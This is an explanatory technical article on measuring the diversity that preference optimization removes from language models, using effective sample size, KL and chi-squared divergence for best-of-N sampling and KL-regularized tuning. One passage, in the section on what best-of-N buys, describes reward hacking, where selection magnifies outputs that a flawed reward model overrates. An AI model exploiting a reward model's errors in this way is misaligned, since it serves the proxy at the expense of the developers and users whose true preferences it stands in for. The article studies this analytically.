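# Effective sample size as a measure of the diversity lost to preference optimization

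## What is effective sample size, and how could it measure lost diversity?

When some observations in a dataset count more than others, the effective sample size (ESS) is the number of equally weighted observations that would give an equally precise estimate. For example, if a survey of 1,000 people with very uneven weights is only as precise as a simple random sample of 500, its ESS is 500. Survey statisticians have used ESS since the 1960s, and people who run computer simulations have used it since the 1990s.

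Preference optimization of language and image models produces similar weights. Developers start with a model that can give many different answers to the same request, and they shift it towards the answers that people like. Some answers become more probable and others less so. If a handful of answers end up with nearly all the probability, the model has lost variety, and ESS could be used to measure the loss. Whether it is a good measure depends on what the weights are and where they come from.

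### From comparisons to a reward

For any prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer and generates an answer by sampling from that distribution. Let π_ref(y) be the probability of output y under the reference model, which is the model before some optimization step. The reference model has usually already learned to follow instructions. Developers then collect human preferences, fit a reward model to them, and optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Lambert (2025) describes it in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

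The preferences are usually comparisons, because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. One of Lambert's examples is a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, which has no correct answer. An annotator reads two poems and picks one.

A reward model converts many such choices into a score r for each answer. The standard way to do this is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability that answer i beats answer j depend on the gap between their scores:

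P(i beats j) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j)))

A gap of 0 gives i an even chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives it a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. In practice the reward model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and training adjusts it to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, because only the differences between scores matter.

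The scores therefore measure how reliably one answer wins, but not why it wins. A gap of 1 could mean that each annotator picks the first poem about 73% of the time, or that 73% of annotators always prefer the first poem and the other 27% never do. The reward model gives both cases the same score, although they are very different for a developer worried about variety.

### Selecting, training and guiding

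The simplest use of a reward model is to select among outputs. In best-of-N sampling, the developer draws N outputs from the reference model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest reward. Lambert stresses that this does not modify the underlying model. But it changes the distribution of answers that users receive, and one can measure how far the new distribution is from the old one.

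Training changes the model itself. The usual objective rewards high scores and charges a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

maximize (average reward under π) − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

Here π is the distribution after optimization, KL is a measure of distance defined below, and β controls how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference distribution π_ref. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution, which is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). This solution, called the exponential tilt, multiplies each output's old probability by an exponential of its reward and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. A smaller β shifts more probability toward high-reward outputs. A real training run only approximates this optimum, but the formula lets us calculate the distribution that maximizes the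 objective. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) sets up the same objective for image generators, with the pre-trained image model as the reference.

Image generators of this type, called diffusion models, begin with random noise and remove it in many small steps. Another approach is to steer those steps. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) names two classic versions. In classifier guidance, an external classifier steers the process towards the desired kind of image. Classifier-free guidance builds the classifier into the base model and lets the user set the strength of the steering with a parameter called the guidance scale.

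Preference optimization here means all of these methods, and π is the tuned distribution for each, even best-of-N, which doesn't change the model's parameters.

### The importance weight

The importance weight of an output is the factor by which its probability has changed:

w(y) = π(y) / π_ref(y)

A weight of 2 means the output has become twice as likely, and a weight of 0 means the model no longer produces it. Suppose the reference model writes only four goldfish poems, each a quarter of the time, and the reward model scores them 0, 1, 2 and 3. With β = 1, the tilt multiplies their probabilities by exp(0), exp(1), exp(2) and exp(3), which are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09. Dividing each of these by their sum, 31.19, gives the new probabilities. Halving β to 0.5 replaces exp(r) with exp(2r).

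| Poem | Reward | π_ref | π with exp(r) | w with exp(r) | π with exp(2r) | w with exp(2r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.032 | 0.13 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.087 | 0.35 | 0.016 | 0.06 |
| C | 2 | 0.25 | 0.237 | 0.95 | 0.117 | 0.47 |
| D | 3 | 0.25 | 0.644 | 2.58 | 0.865 | 3.46 |

Weighting by exp(r) multiplies poem D's probability by 2.58 and reduces poem A's to about an eighth of its old value. Poem C's probability falls slightly, even though it has the second-highest reward of the four.

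The average weight under the reference model is always 1, because multiplying each w by π_ref and summing cancels the π_ref and leaves the sum of π, which is 1. Since this average stays the same however far the distribution has moved, ESS measures the movement through the spread of the weights instead.

### Where effective sample size comes from

For any set of weights,

ESS = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

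Leslie Kish, a survey statistician, introduced the idea in a 1965 textbook. Surveys rarely reach everyone equally, so analysts give more weight to replies from under-represented people. This can remove a bias, but it makes the average less precise because it depends more heavily on fewer people. Little and Vartivarian, in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, quote Kish's later rule that weighting raises the variance of the average by a proportion equal to cv², where cv is the coefficient of variation of the weights (their standard deviation divided by their mean). The rule assumes that the replies have roughly constant variance. Dividing the sample size by 1 + cv² gives the formula above.

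The same expression appears in importance sampling, a simulation method that *Importance Sampling* (Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues, 2015) dates to the early 1950s. The method estimates an average under one distribution, the target, using samples from another, the proposal. It weights each sample by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal. If the distributions differ a lot, a few samples carry most of the weight and the estimate becomes unreliable.

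*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces ESS in this field to a 1992 technical report by the statistician Augustine Kong, with a first application to missing data two years later. The paper puts the number of publications that use ESS in the thousands. ESS is usually interpreted as the number of samples, drawn directly from the target, that would have given an estimate with the same variance. The paper shows that the familiar formula only roughly approximates this number. The formula gives values from 1, when a single sample has all the weight, to the full number of samples, when all the weights are equal.

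To apply this to preference optimization, let the reference model be the proposal and the tuned distribution the target. The sums then run over draws from the reference model. In the goldfish case the four poems are equally likely, so one copy of each can stand for a large sample. Multiplying every weight by the same constant leaves ESS unchanged, which means that the raw values of exp(r) will do:

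ESS = (1 + 2.72 + 7.39 + 20.09)² / (1² + 2.72² + 7.39² + 20.09²) = 973.0 / 466.4 = 2.09

Weighting by exp(r) leaves the equivalent of 2.09 poems out of 4, and weighting by exp(2r) leaves 1.31. All four poems remain possible in both cases, so ESS does not measure how many outputs are still possible.

Dividing by the number of draws gives the ESS fraction, which is 0.52 for exp(r) and 0.33 for exp(2r). Because the average weight is 1, the fraction for a very large sample simplifies to

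ESS fraction = 1 / (reference model's average of w²)

### How ESS relates to KL divergence

People who train models seldom report ESS. They report KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler), the same quantity that appears in the training objective. It is the average logarithm of the weight, with the average taken over the tuned distribution:

KL(π‖π_ref) = average of ln w under π

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The order of its arguments matters. Reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), stays finite when the tuned distribution drops an output. For example, deleting poem A and sharing its probability equally among the rest gives a reverse KL of only ln(4/3), or 0.29 nats. Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), becomes infinite in that case. Preference optimization normally penalizes reverse KL, so the penalty for deleting an output is finite and can be small.

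ESS belongs with a different measure, the chi-squared divergence. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) defines it as the reference model's average of (w − 1)². Expanding the square gives the average of w², minus twice the average of w, plus 1. The average of w is 1, so what remains is

chi-squared = (reference model's average of w²) − 1

This agrees with the formula in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025). Substituting it into the ESS fraction gives 1/(1 + chi-squared). *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) describes this connection as well known. It also shows that the worst-case mean squared error of importance sampling with N samples, over all quantities between −1 and 1, is at most 4(1 + chi-squared)/N, and that in several limiting cases a sample much smaller than 1 + chi-squared is certain to fail.

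One more name is useful. The Rényi divergence of order 2, or D₂, is the logarithm of the reference model's average of w². The whole chain is then

ESS fraction = 1/(1 + chi-squared) = exp(−D₂)

KL enters by a short calculation from these published formulas. Sanz-Alonso and Wang note that the average of w² under the proposal equals the average of w under the target, because one factor of w converts the first kind of average into the second. So D₂ is the logarithm of an average of w, while KL is the average of the logarithm of w, both taken over the tuned distribution. The logarithm curves downwards, and for any such curve the average of the logarithms cannot exceed the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). Hence D₂ is at least as large as KL, and

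ESS fraction ≤ exp(−KL)

The goldfish numbers obey this with some room to spare:

| Weighting | KL (nats) | exp(−KL) | D₂ (nats) | ESS fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(r) | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| exp(2r) | 0.93 | 0.39 | 1.11 | 0.33 |

The two sides are equal only when every surviving output has the same weight. For example, a filter that passes the best tenth of the reference model's outputs and blocks the rest makes each survivor ten times as likely. The average of w² is then 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the ESS fraction is 0.1. KL is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, and exp(−2.30) is also 0.1.

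So a known KL sets an upper limit on the ESS fraction. The limit is 5% at 3 nats and about 1 in 22,000 at 10 nats. It applies to each prompt separately. Suppose half the prompts have a KL of zero and the other half have a KL of 6 nats. The average KL is 3 nats, but the average ESS fraction can be about 50%, because the prompts with zero KL have an ESS fraction of 1.

Many training runs use a KL budget, a limit on how far π may move, but this limit doesn't guarantee any minimum ESS. Suppose the reference model writes a particular poem once in a million draws. The tuned distribution writes it once in twenty, and every other poem becomes 5% less likely. The rare poem's weight is 50,000. KL is only 0.49 nats, because the large logarithm applies to a twentieth of the output, but the average of w² is about 2,500, so the ESS fraction is 0.04%. If the poem instead goes from once in a trillion draws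 to once in fifty, KL falls slightly, to 0.45 nats, and the ESS fraction drops to about 2.5 in a billion. With ever rarer poems, the ESS fraction can get arbitrarily close to zero within the same KL budget.

The poem in this example is an extreme outlier, so a method in actual use may not behave this way. That depends on how the method spreads its weights.

### Reading the fraction as surviving variety

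The proposal is to treat the ESS fraction as the share of the reference model's variety that survives preference optimization. By that measure, the exp(r) tilt keeps 52% of the variety in the four poems, and the exp(2r) tilt keeps 33%.

The filter that passes the best tenth is the easiest case for treating ESS as a measure of diversity. Its ESS fraction is one tenth, and most people would agree that, in some sense, a tenth of the variety is left. For uneven weights, an argument comes from Hill numbers, which are used in the general study of diversity and express it as an effective number of equally likely options. The order of a Hill number, q, sets how heavily common options count. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses the Hill number of order 1, the exponential of the entropy, to describe a language model's choice of its next token (a word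 or piece of a word). A value of 4 means the choice is as uncertain as a fair draw from four candidates. The Hill number of order 2 is 1 divided by the sum of the squared probabilities. Replacing the probabilities with the normalized weights gives the formula for ESS.

For the four poems, the order-2 Hill number of the tuned distribution under exp(r) is 2.09, exactly the same as its ESS. The order-1 number is 2.58, which is 4 × exp(−KL). Both results follow from the formulas only because the reference model is uniform over its poems. If it gave some poems higher probability than others, ESS and the Hill number of the tuned distribution would differ.

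Published work mostly uses ESS for purposes other than measuring diversity. For example, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, calculate it for the same weights discussed here, π/π_ref. They use these weights to estimate how well best-of-N would do on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from one graded reference-model answer per problem. With N = 1 the weights are all equal and the ESS is the full 3,973 problems. At N = 256 it is about 25, and at N = 512 about 10, with only 0.5% of the problems carrying any weight. Schweisthal and colleagues treat this as a warning about their estimates, which do become less trustworthy at the largest values of N. They draw no conclusion about how varied the selected answers are. Elvira and colleagues would presumably object to such a conclusion, since one of their complaints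 about ESS is that it depends only on the weights and ignores what the samples are.

Researchers measure diversity with other metrics. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) is about probability ratios, but it assesses diversity with predictive entropy (how spread out the model's probabilities are), self-BLEU (how much the wording of a model's outputs overlaps) and distinct-1 (the share of words that are not repeats). *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) uses an "effective entropy" that counts only answers that an automatic checker accepts. It rises both when more of the probability falls on accepted answers and when the accepted answers are more varied. None of these measures compares the tuned distribution with the reference model output by output, as ESS does. A model whose outputs had little variety before tuning, and which tuning left unchanged,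 would score badly on all of them but have an ESS fraction of 1.

Squaring the weight also needs a justification. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* says that, without one particular assumption about errors in the reward model, there is no prior reason to prefer chi-squared to any other measure of discrepancy. The choice can matter a lot. For the poem whose probability rose from one in a million to one in twenty, exp(−KL) is 61% but the ESS fraction is 0.04%, even though 95% of the tuned distribution's output keeps its old proportions.

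## How much does best-of-N sampling remove?

Best-of-N sampling is the easiest method to analyse, because an output's weight depends only on its rank among the reference model's outputs. As long as the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice, N alone determines the KL divergence and the ESS, regardless of the reward model's quality.

### From N draws to a weight

An output's rank u is the share of the reference model's outputs that score lower. The worst output has rank 0, the median output 0.5 and the best 1.

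1. A single draw from the reference model is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1, so the density of its rank is 1 everywhere.
2. The best of N draws has a rank below u only if all N draws do, which happens with probability u^N.
3. The density of the winner's rank is the derivative of u^N, which is N·u^(N−1).
4. Dividing the winner's density by the density of a single draw gives the importance weight:

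w = N·u^(N−1)

The first three steps follow *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026), which uses them to calculate the average reward of the selected output.

With N = 16, the best output has a weight of 16, the maximum. A median-ranked output beats each of its 15 rivals half the time, so it beats all of them once in 32,768 attempts. It has 16 chances to be among the draws, so its weight is 16/32,768, or about 0.0005. If the reference model gives a particular median answer once in a thousand draws, a user of best-of-16 sees it about once in two million. The break-even rank is 0.83, so the top 17% of outputs gain probability and the rest lose it. Half of the returned answers come from the top 4%.

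The size of the reward gaps doesn't affect the weights. The median output has a weight of 0.0005 whether it scores 0.01 or 10 below the best output. An exponential tilt with β = 1 would give the two outputs almost the same weight if the gap were 0.01, but very different weights if it were 10. Best-of-N can therefore remove answers that the reward model scores nearly as high as the winner. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Garbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that best-of-N is essentially equivalent to RLHF with a transformed reward. The weight formula shows this too, because N·u^(N−1) is an exponential tilt with reward ln u and β = 1/(N − 1).

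### KL divergence and ESS

KL is the average of ln w over the tuned distribution, and here ln w = ln N + (N − 1)·ln u. Under the tuned distribution ln u averages −1/N, so

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The reference model's average of w² is the integral of N²·u^(2N−2) from 0 to 1, which equals N²/(2N − 1). Subtracting 1 gives

chi-squared = (N − 1)²/(2N − 1)

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, derives both formulas, along with similar ones for other divergences. Mroueh lists divergences rather than ESS, but the ESS fraction is 1/(1 + chi-squared), so

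ESS fraction = (2N − 1)/N², or about 2/N

| N | KL (nats) | ESS fraction | Outputs that gain probability | Weight of a median-ranked output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.44 | top 37% | 0.5 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.12 | top 17% | 0.0005 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.031 | top 6% | 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 256 | 4.55 | 0.0078 | top 2% | 4 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |

By this measure, best-of-16 loses as much diversity as a filter that keeps only the best 12% of outputs. For large N, doubling N roughly halves the ESS fraction but adds only about 0.7 nats to the KL divergence.

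Under best-of-N, the ESS fraction stays close to its upper limit, exp(−KL). For large N, the limit is about 2.72/N and the actual fraction is 2/N, which is 74% of the limit. The fraction stays close because no weight can exceed N. For example, to make one rare poem 50,000 times as likely, best-of-N would need at least 50,000 draws per answer.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses KL(π‖π_ref) to measure how much optimization has taken place, and its slow growth is convenient for that purpose. But it barely reflects the answers that have almost disappeared, because it averages over the answers the tuned model still produces. Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), includes those lost answers because it averages over the reference model's output instead. Mroueh's formula for it is N − 1 − ln N, which is 12 nats at N = 16 and 249 nats at N = 256.

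### When outputs repeat

These formulas assume that the N draws are all different. Many papers have used the KL formula without stating this condition. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the formula is an upper bound on the true KL and is not exact in general.

Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-N returns the worse output only if all N draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^N. As N grows, the better output's probability approaches 1 and its weight approaches 2. The true KL therefore never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 4.55 nats at N = 256 and keeps growing with N.

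The ESS fraction in this example never falls below one half. The two weights must average 1, so the average of w² is at most (0² + 2²)/2 = 2. One half is a sensible limit because one of the two outputs is left at that point. The formula, however, would give 0.12 at N = 16 and 0.0078 at N = 256.

The general case works in the same way. An output with probability p occupies a band of ranks of width p, and its weight is the average of N·u^(N−1) over that band. Beirami and colleagues give the exact probability of each output under best-of-N, and dividing it by p gives

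w = (F^N − G^N)/p

where F is the share of the reference model's outputs that score no higher than this one and G is the share that score strictly lower. Averaging over a band evens out the weights, so the average of w² can only fall. The formula (2N − 1)/N² is therefore a minimum for the ESS fraction, just as the KL formula is a maximum for KL. Mroueh proves the corresponding bound on chi-squared, and does so even when different outputs receive the same reward, a case that Beirami and colleagues exclude.

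Repeats soon make the formula inaccurate for the four equally likely goldfish poems. At N = 4, their ESS fraction is 0.47, close to the formula's 0.44. At N = 16, it is 0.26, while the formula gives 0.12. The fraction can never go below 0.25, the reference probability of the best poem.

In other cases the ESS fraction levels off and then drops again. Beirami and colleagues construct a model with five outputs. The best has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four split the remaining probability equally. By their exact formula, the ESS fraction is 0.25 at N = 20, when best-of-N nearly always returns the second-best output. At N = 10,000 it is 0.00025, because the draws include the best output more often than not. A developer who measured the loss only at small N would miss the second drop.

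The KL formula is accurate when repeats are rare. Beirami and colleagues show that its error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. At N = 256, this bound guarantees an error below 0.1 nats only if no output is more likely than about 1 in 1.3 million. Long essays probably meet this condition, but short factual answers don't. When Beirami and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 9B model prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already well above the true KL at N of about 20.

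### A measured case

For the 3,973 GSM8K problems that Schweisthal and colleagues used, the formula gives an ESS of 31 at N = 256 and 15.5 at N = 512. Their measured values are lower, about 25 and 10, which seems odd at first because the formula is supposed to give a minimum.

The ESS is below the formula's value because they estimated the weights, and the estimates are more uneven than the true weights. They assume no access to the model's probabilities, so they estimate each answer's rank by comparing it with 511 other stored answers to the same problem. At N = 512, an answer gets a nonzero weight only if none of the other 511 outscores it. Without repeats, this would happen for one problem in 512, or about 8 problems. These would all have the same weight, so the ESS would be about 8. The same calculation for N = 256 gives an ESS of about 23.

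Repeated answers would explain why the measured values are slightly above 23 and 8. When several stored answers are copies of the winner, each copy gets part of the weight. At N = 512, 0.5% of problems had a nonzero weight, which is roughly 20 problems instead of 8.

Schweisthal and colleagues use ESS to judge an estimator, not to measure diversity, and the low values correctly indicated that the estimator was unreliable. At N = 256, the 95% confidence intervals from their main method contained the true accuracy only 75% to 90% of the time, depending on the models. Each ESS value covers one graded answer per problem, so it doesn't directly measure how varied the answers to any one problem are. But under the formula, every problem has the same distribution of weights if no answers repeat, so the ESS fraction across problems equals the fraction within each.

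Someone who asks many different questions may not notice any loss of diversity. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) reports the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, over all outputs in an evaluation dataset. For watermarked outputs of Llama-3.1-8B, best-of-2 raised the ratio slightly, from 0.100 to 0.103 with one watermarking scheme and from 0.103 to 0.106 with another. This was a mild test, since the ESS fraction at N = 2 is still 0.75. The ratio also depends heavily on how varied the prompts are, whereas ESS measures the diversity of possible answers to a single prompt.

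### What the loss buys

Best-of-N sampling trades variety for a higher win rate. Beirami and colleagues prove that its output beats a fresh output from the reference model at most N/(N + 1) of the time, when outputs are compared by reward and ties count as half a win. Intuitively, each of N + 1 independent draws is equally likely to be the best, and best-of-N chooses from N of them. The limit is 80% at N = 4, 94.1% at N = 16 and 99.6% at N = 256, and the win rate is close to it when repeats are rare. Going from 16 to 256 then adds 5.5 percentage points to the win rate and divides the ESS fraction by more than 15.

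No other method could achieve the same win rate at a much lower cost in ESS. Without repeats, the win rate is simply the average rank under the tuned distribution, so one can calculate which weights give the highest ESS for a given win rate W. These weights are zero below some cutoff rank and rise in a straight line above it. For any W of at least two thirds, they give

highest possible ESS fraction = 2.25·(1 − W)

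Best-of-N sampling keeps an effective sample size fraction of about 2·(1 − W), where W is the win rate. At a win rate of 94.1%, best-of-16 keeps 0.121, while the highest possible fraction is 0.132. Best-of-2, whose weight is 2u, keeps exactly the highest fraction possible at its win rate.

The choice between KL and ESS can change how methods compare. Beirami and colleagues also study a method that keeps drawing until an output passes a reward threshold, and find that best-of-N offers a better trade-off between win rate and KL. At a 94.1% win rate, the threshold method has a KL of 2.14 nats, against 1.84 for best-of-16. But the two methods have almost the same ESS fraction (0.118 for the threshold method), and the threshold method needs 8.5 draws on average instead of 16.

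All these win rates take the reward model's word for which answer is better. If the reward model makes mistakes, a larger N can make the answers worse by the standard that developers actually care about. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block analyse this case. They let ε be the rate at which the reward model and the true preferences disagree about two random outputs of the reference model. They then compare best-of-N with any other distribution that one might hope to match, and show that its true win rate falls short by at most a constant multiple of

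N·ε·ln(1/ε) + E

The first term grows with N. Best-of-N can make an output up to N times as likely, so it can magnify the reward model's mistakes by up to the same factor. This is reward hacking, in which selection favours outputs that the reward model overrates. E is the rival distribution's probability above a weight of N/ln(1/ε). It shrinks as N grows, because more draws make it easier to find the outputs that the rival favours.

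The best N balances the two terms. Sriraman and Block prove that no method that only samples from the reference model and scores the samples can improve on this balance by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case. In that sense, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal for win rate. Huang and colleagues had earlier found it suboptimal when the goal is average true reward instead.

The theorem shows how the shortfall scales but is little help in choosing N for a real system. Even with an unusually good reward model that misjudges only 1 pair in 100, the first term alone passes 1 at N = 22, which makes the bound uninformative because no win rate can fall short by more than 1. Sriraman and Block also show that some loss of diversity is unavoidable. Even with a perfect reward model, matching a rival whose weights go up to M can require roughly M draws, and best-of-N with that many draws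 has an ESS fraction of about 2/M. They propose a variant that returns a random output from the top N/M draws. As N grows, its ESS fraction stays near 1/M and its guarantee doesn't get worse.

Schweisthal and colleagues' results on GSM8K show how much the benefit of best-of-N sampling can vary for the same N. Best-of-256 raised the accuracy of the small model Gemma-2-2B by 23.7 percentage points with the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2, but by only 4.2 points with OASST-RM-2.1. For the stronger Qwen3.5-4B, Skywork gave a gain of 3.1 points and OASST a loss of 1.5. The best choice for Qwen with OASST was N = 1, which means no selection. The formula's minimum ESS fraction at N = 256 is 0.0078 in all four cases.

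## How much does KL-regularized reinforcement learning remove for the same KL?

Researchers often compare optimization methods at equal KL divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), for example, measures optimization effort by a KL budget for both best-of-N and the exponential tilt. But KL sets only an upper limit on ESS. Best-of-N stays close to that limit, while the tilt, which is the optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning, can fall far below it. If rewards are normally distributed and the tilt has the same KL as best-of-16, its ESS fraction is about a fifth of best-of-16's.

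### Why the optimum is an exponential tilt

The training objective is the average reward under π minus β · KL(π‖π_ref). Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives its optimum in a few lines. Start with the tilt as a candidate:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the reference model's average of exp(r/β), which makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

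r(y) = β · ln Z + β · ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y))

Substituting this for the reward in the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

objective = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so the tilt is the only optimum. Training therefore amounts to reducing the tuned distribution's KL from the tilt. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) relies on the same identity.

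The tilt maximizes the objective, so no distribution with the same KL from the reference model has a higher average reward. Each β therefore corresponds to one KL budget, and a smaller β means a larger budget.

### KL budgets in practice

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early RLHF paper, set a target KL for some experiments because runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. A controller adjusted β during training to keep the KL near the target. If the measured KL was 10% above the target, the controller raised β by 1%, and no single adjustment could exceed 2%. The target was 6 nats for a model trained to continue stories with vivid description and 10 nats for one trained to continue them in a positive tone. If the KL were exactly 6 nats on every prompt,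 the ESS fraction could be at most 0.25%.

According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, developers have since gone back to small fixed values of β, such as 0.05 in the open-instruct training code. Many recipes have no KL term at all, especially in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic checker replaces the reward model. The developers of GLM-5 removed the term to speed up improvement, and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 were trained without one. *Olmo 3* (2025) leaves out the KL term to allow less restricted updates, and reports that this caused neither over-optimization nor instability. Lambert and colleagues tested a small KL penalty in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. Training collapsed less severely with the penalty, but the reward was lower, so they set β to 0.

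An older result also suggests that dropping the penalty does little harm to reward quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a KL penalty raised the score from the reward model at a given KL but did not measurably improve the score from a second, "gold" reward model that stood in for true preferences.

Without the penalty, the objective doesn't limit KL, though a finite training run still ends at a finite KL. Lambert shows a run with β = 0 in which the KL rose and then fluctuated over about a million training episodes.

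### Normally distributed rewards

β alone does not determine the ESS, because the effect of the tilt also depends on how much the rewards vary. Suppose that for one prompt the rewards of the reference model's outputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let z be an output's reward in standard deviations above the mean, and let t = σ/β be the strength of the tilt. The average of exp(t·z) under a standard normal distribution is exp(t²/2), so the importance weight is

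w = exp(t·z − t²/2)

Multiplying the normal curve by this weight moves it up by t standard deviations without changing its shape. The average reward therefore rises by t·σ, or σ²/β. KL is the average of ln w under the tuned distribution, where z averages t:

KL = t² − t²/2 = σ²/(2β²)

For the ESS, the reference model's average of w² is exp(−t²) times the average of exp(2t·z), which is exp(2t²). The product is exp(t²), so

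ESS fraction = exp(−σ²/β²) = exp(−2·KL)

The tilt's ESS fraction is exp(−2KL), the square of the upper limit exp(−KL). At a KL of 6 nats, the limit is 0.25%, but the tilt's ESS fraction is about 6 in a million.

The reward gain also equals σ·√(2·KL), so doubling the gain takes four times the KL. Mroueh proves that the gain grows no faster than the square root of KL, for both tuned models and best-of-N, when the rewards have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's.

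The normal model is realistic only for moderate tilts. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to a standard deviation of 1 and used a fixed β of 0.1 for summaries of news articles. If the rewards for each article's summaries had that spread, the formula would give a KL of 50 nats and a gain of ten standard deviations. The reference model would almost never write a summary that good, if one exists at all. With a β this small, the KL depends on the best outputs available and on how long training lasts.

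### Three rules at the same KL

Best-of-16 has a KL of 1.84 nats. A tilt with β = 0.52σ has the same KL, and so does a filter that passes the top 16% of outputs. The table compares the three for normally distributed rewards.

| Rule | Reward gain | ESS fraction | Weight of a median output | Largest weight | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilt | 1.92σ | 0.025 | 0.16 | unlimited | 1.84 |
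| Best-of-16 | 1.77σ | 0.12 | 0.0005 | 16 | 12 |
| Top 16% only | 1.52σ | 0.16 | 0 | 6.3 | infinite |

At equal KL, the tilt gains the most reward, as it must, but has by far the lowest ESS fraction. When the rules are compared at the same ESS fraction of 0.12, best-of-16 still gains 1.77σ, a filter gains 1.66σ, and the tilt gains the least, at 1.45σ.

The tilt preserves ordinary outputs better than best-of-16 or the filter does. A median output keeps 16% of its probability under the tilt, over 300 times as much as under best-of-16, and the filter removes it completely. Forward KL, which reflects such losses, ranks the three rules in the opposite order to ESS.

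The tilt's ESS is low because a few exceptionally good outputs become much more likely. An output four standard deviations above the mean becomes about 340 times as likely. Half of the average of w² comes from outputs that the reference model produces about once in 16,000 draws, and these make up less than 3% of the tuned distribution. A sample of 1,000 reference outputs would usually contain none of them, so an ESS estimated from that sample would be too high.

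Results on importance sampling differ in a similar way about how many samples a reweighted estimate needs. Agapiou and colleagues find that the number grows in proportion to the chi-squared divergence, which for the tilt means roughly exp(2·KL). Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that about exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient in a fairly general setting. At a KL of 6 nats, that is about 400 samples, compared with about 163,000 under the chi-squared result. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that rare, very large weights dominate chi-squared but count for much less in KL. If exp(−KL) were used as the surviving share, all three rules would keep 16%.

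### Right-or-wrong rewards

In RLVR the reward is 1 if the checker accepts an answer and 0 otherwise. Let q be the reference model's success rate on a prompt. The tilt multiplies the probability of every correct answer by exp(1/β) and then rescales, so all correct answers have one weight and all wrong answers have another. If the success rate after tuning is s, these weights are s/q and (1 − s)/(1 − q), which gives

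ESS fraction = 1 / (s²/q + (1 − s)²/(1 − q))

Dymetman provides matching formulas for KL and for the β that leads to a given success rate. For a prompt with a 25% success rate before tuning, they give:

| β | Success rate after tuning | KL (nats) | ESS fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| 0.30 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 0.18 | 99% | 1.32 | 0.26 |
| approaching 0 | approaching 100% | 1.39 | 0.25 |

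As β approaches 0, the optimum approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers. In this limit, the KL is −ln q and the ESS fraction is q, where q is the reference model's success rate. The ESS fraction therefore equals its upper bound, exp(−KL), as it does for any filter.

Typical values of β are close to this extreme. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes β = 1 as far above the values common in RLVR, such as 0.04. With β = 0.04 and q = 25%, the optimum would give a wrong answer about once in 24 billion attempts. But the same β affects each prompt differently. Dymetman calculates that reaching 90% success takes a β of 0.23 when the reference success rate is 10%, and 0.45 when it is 50%.

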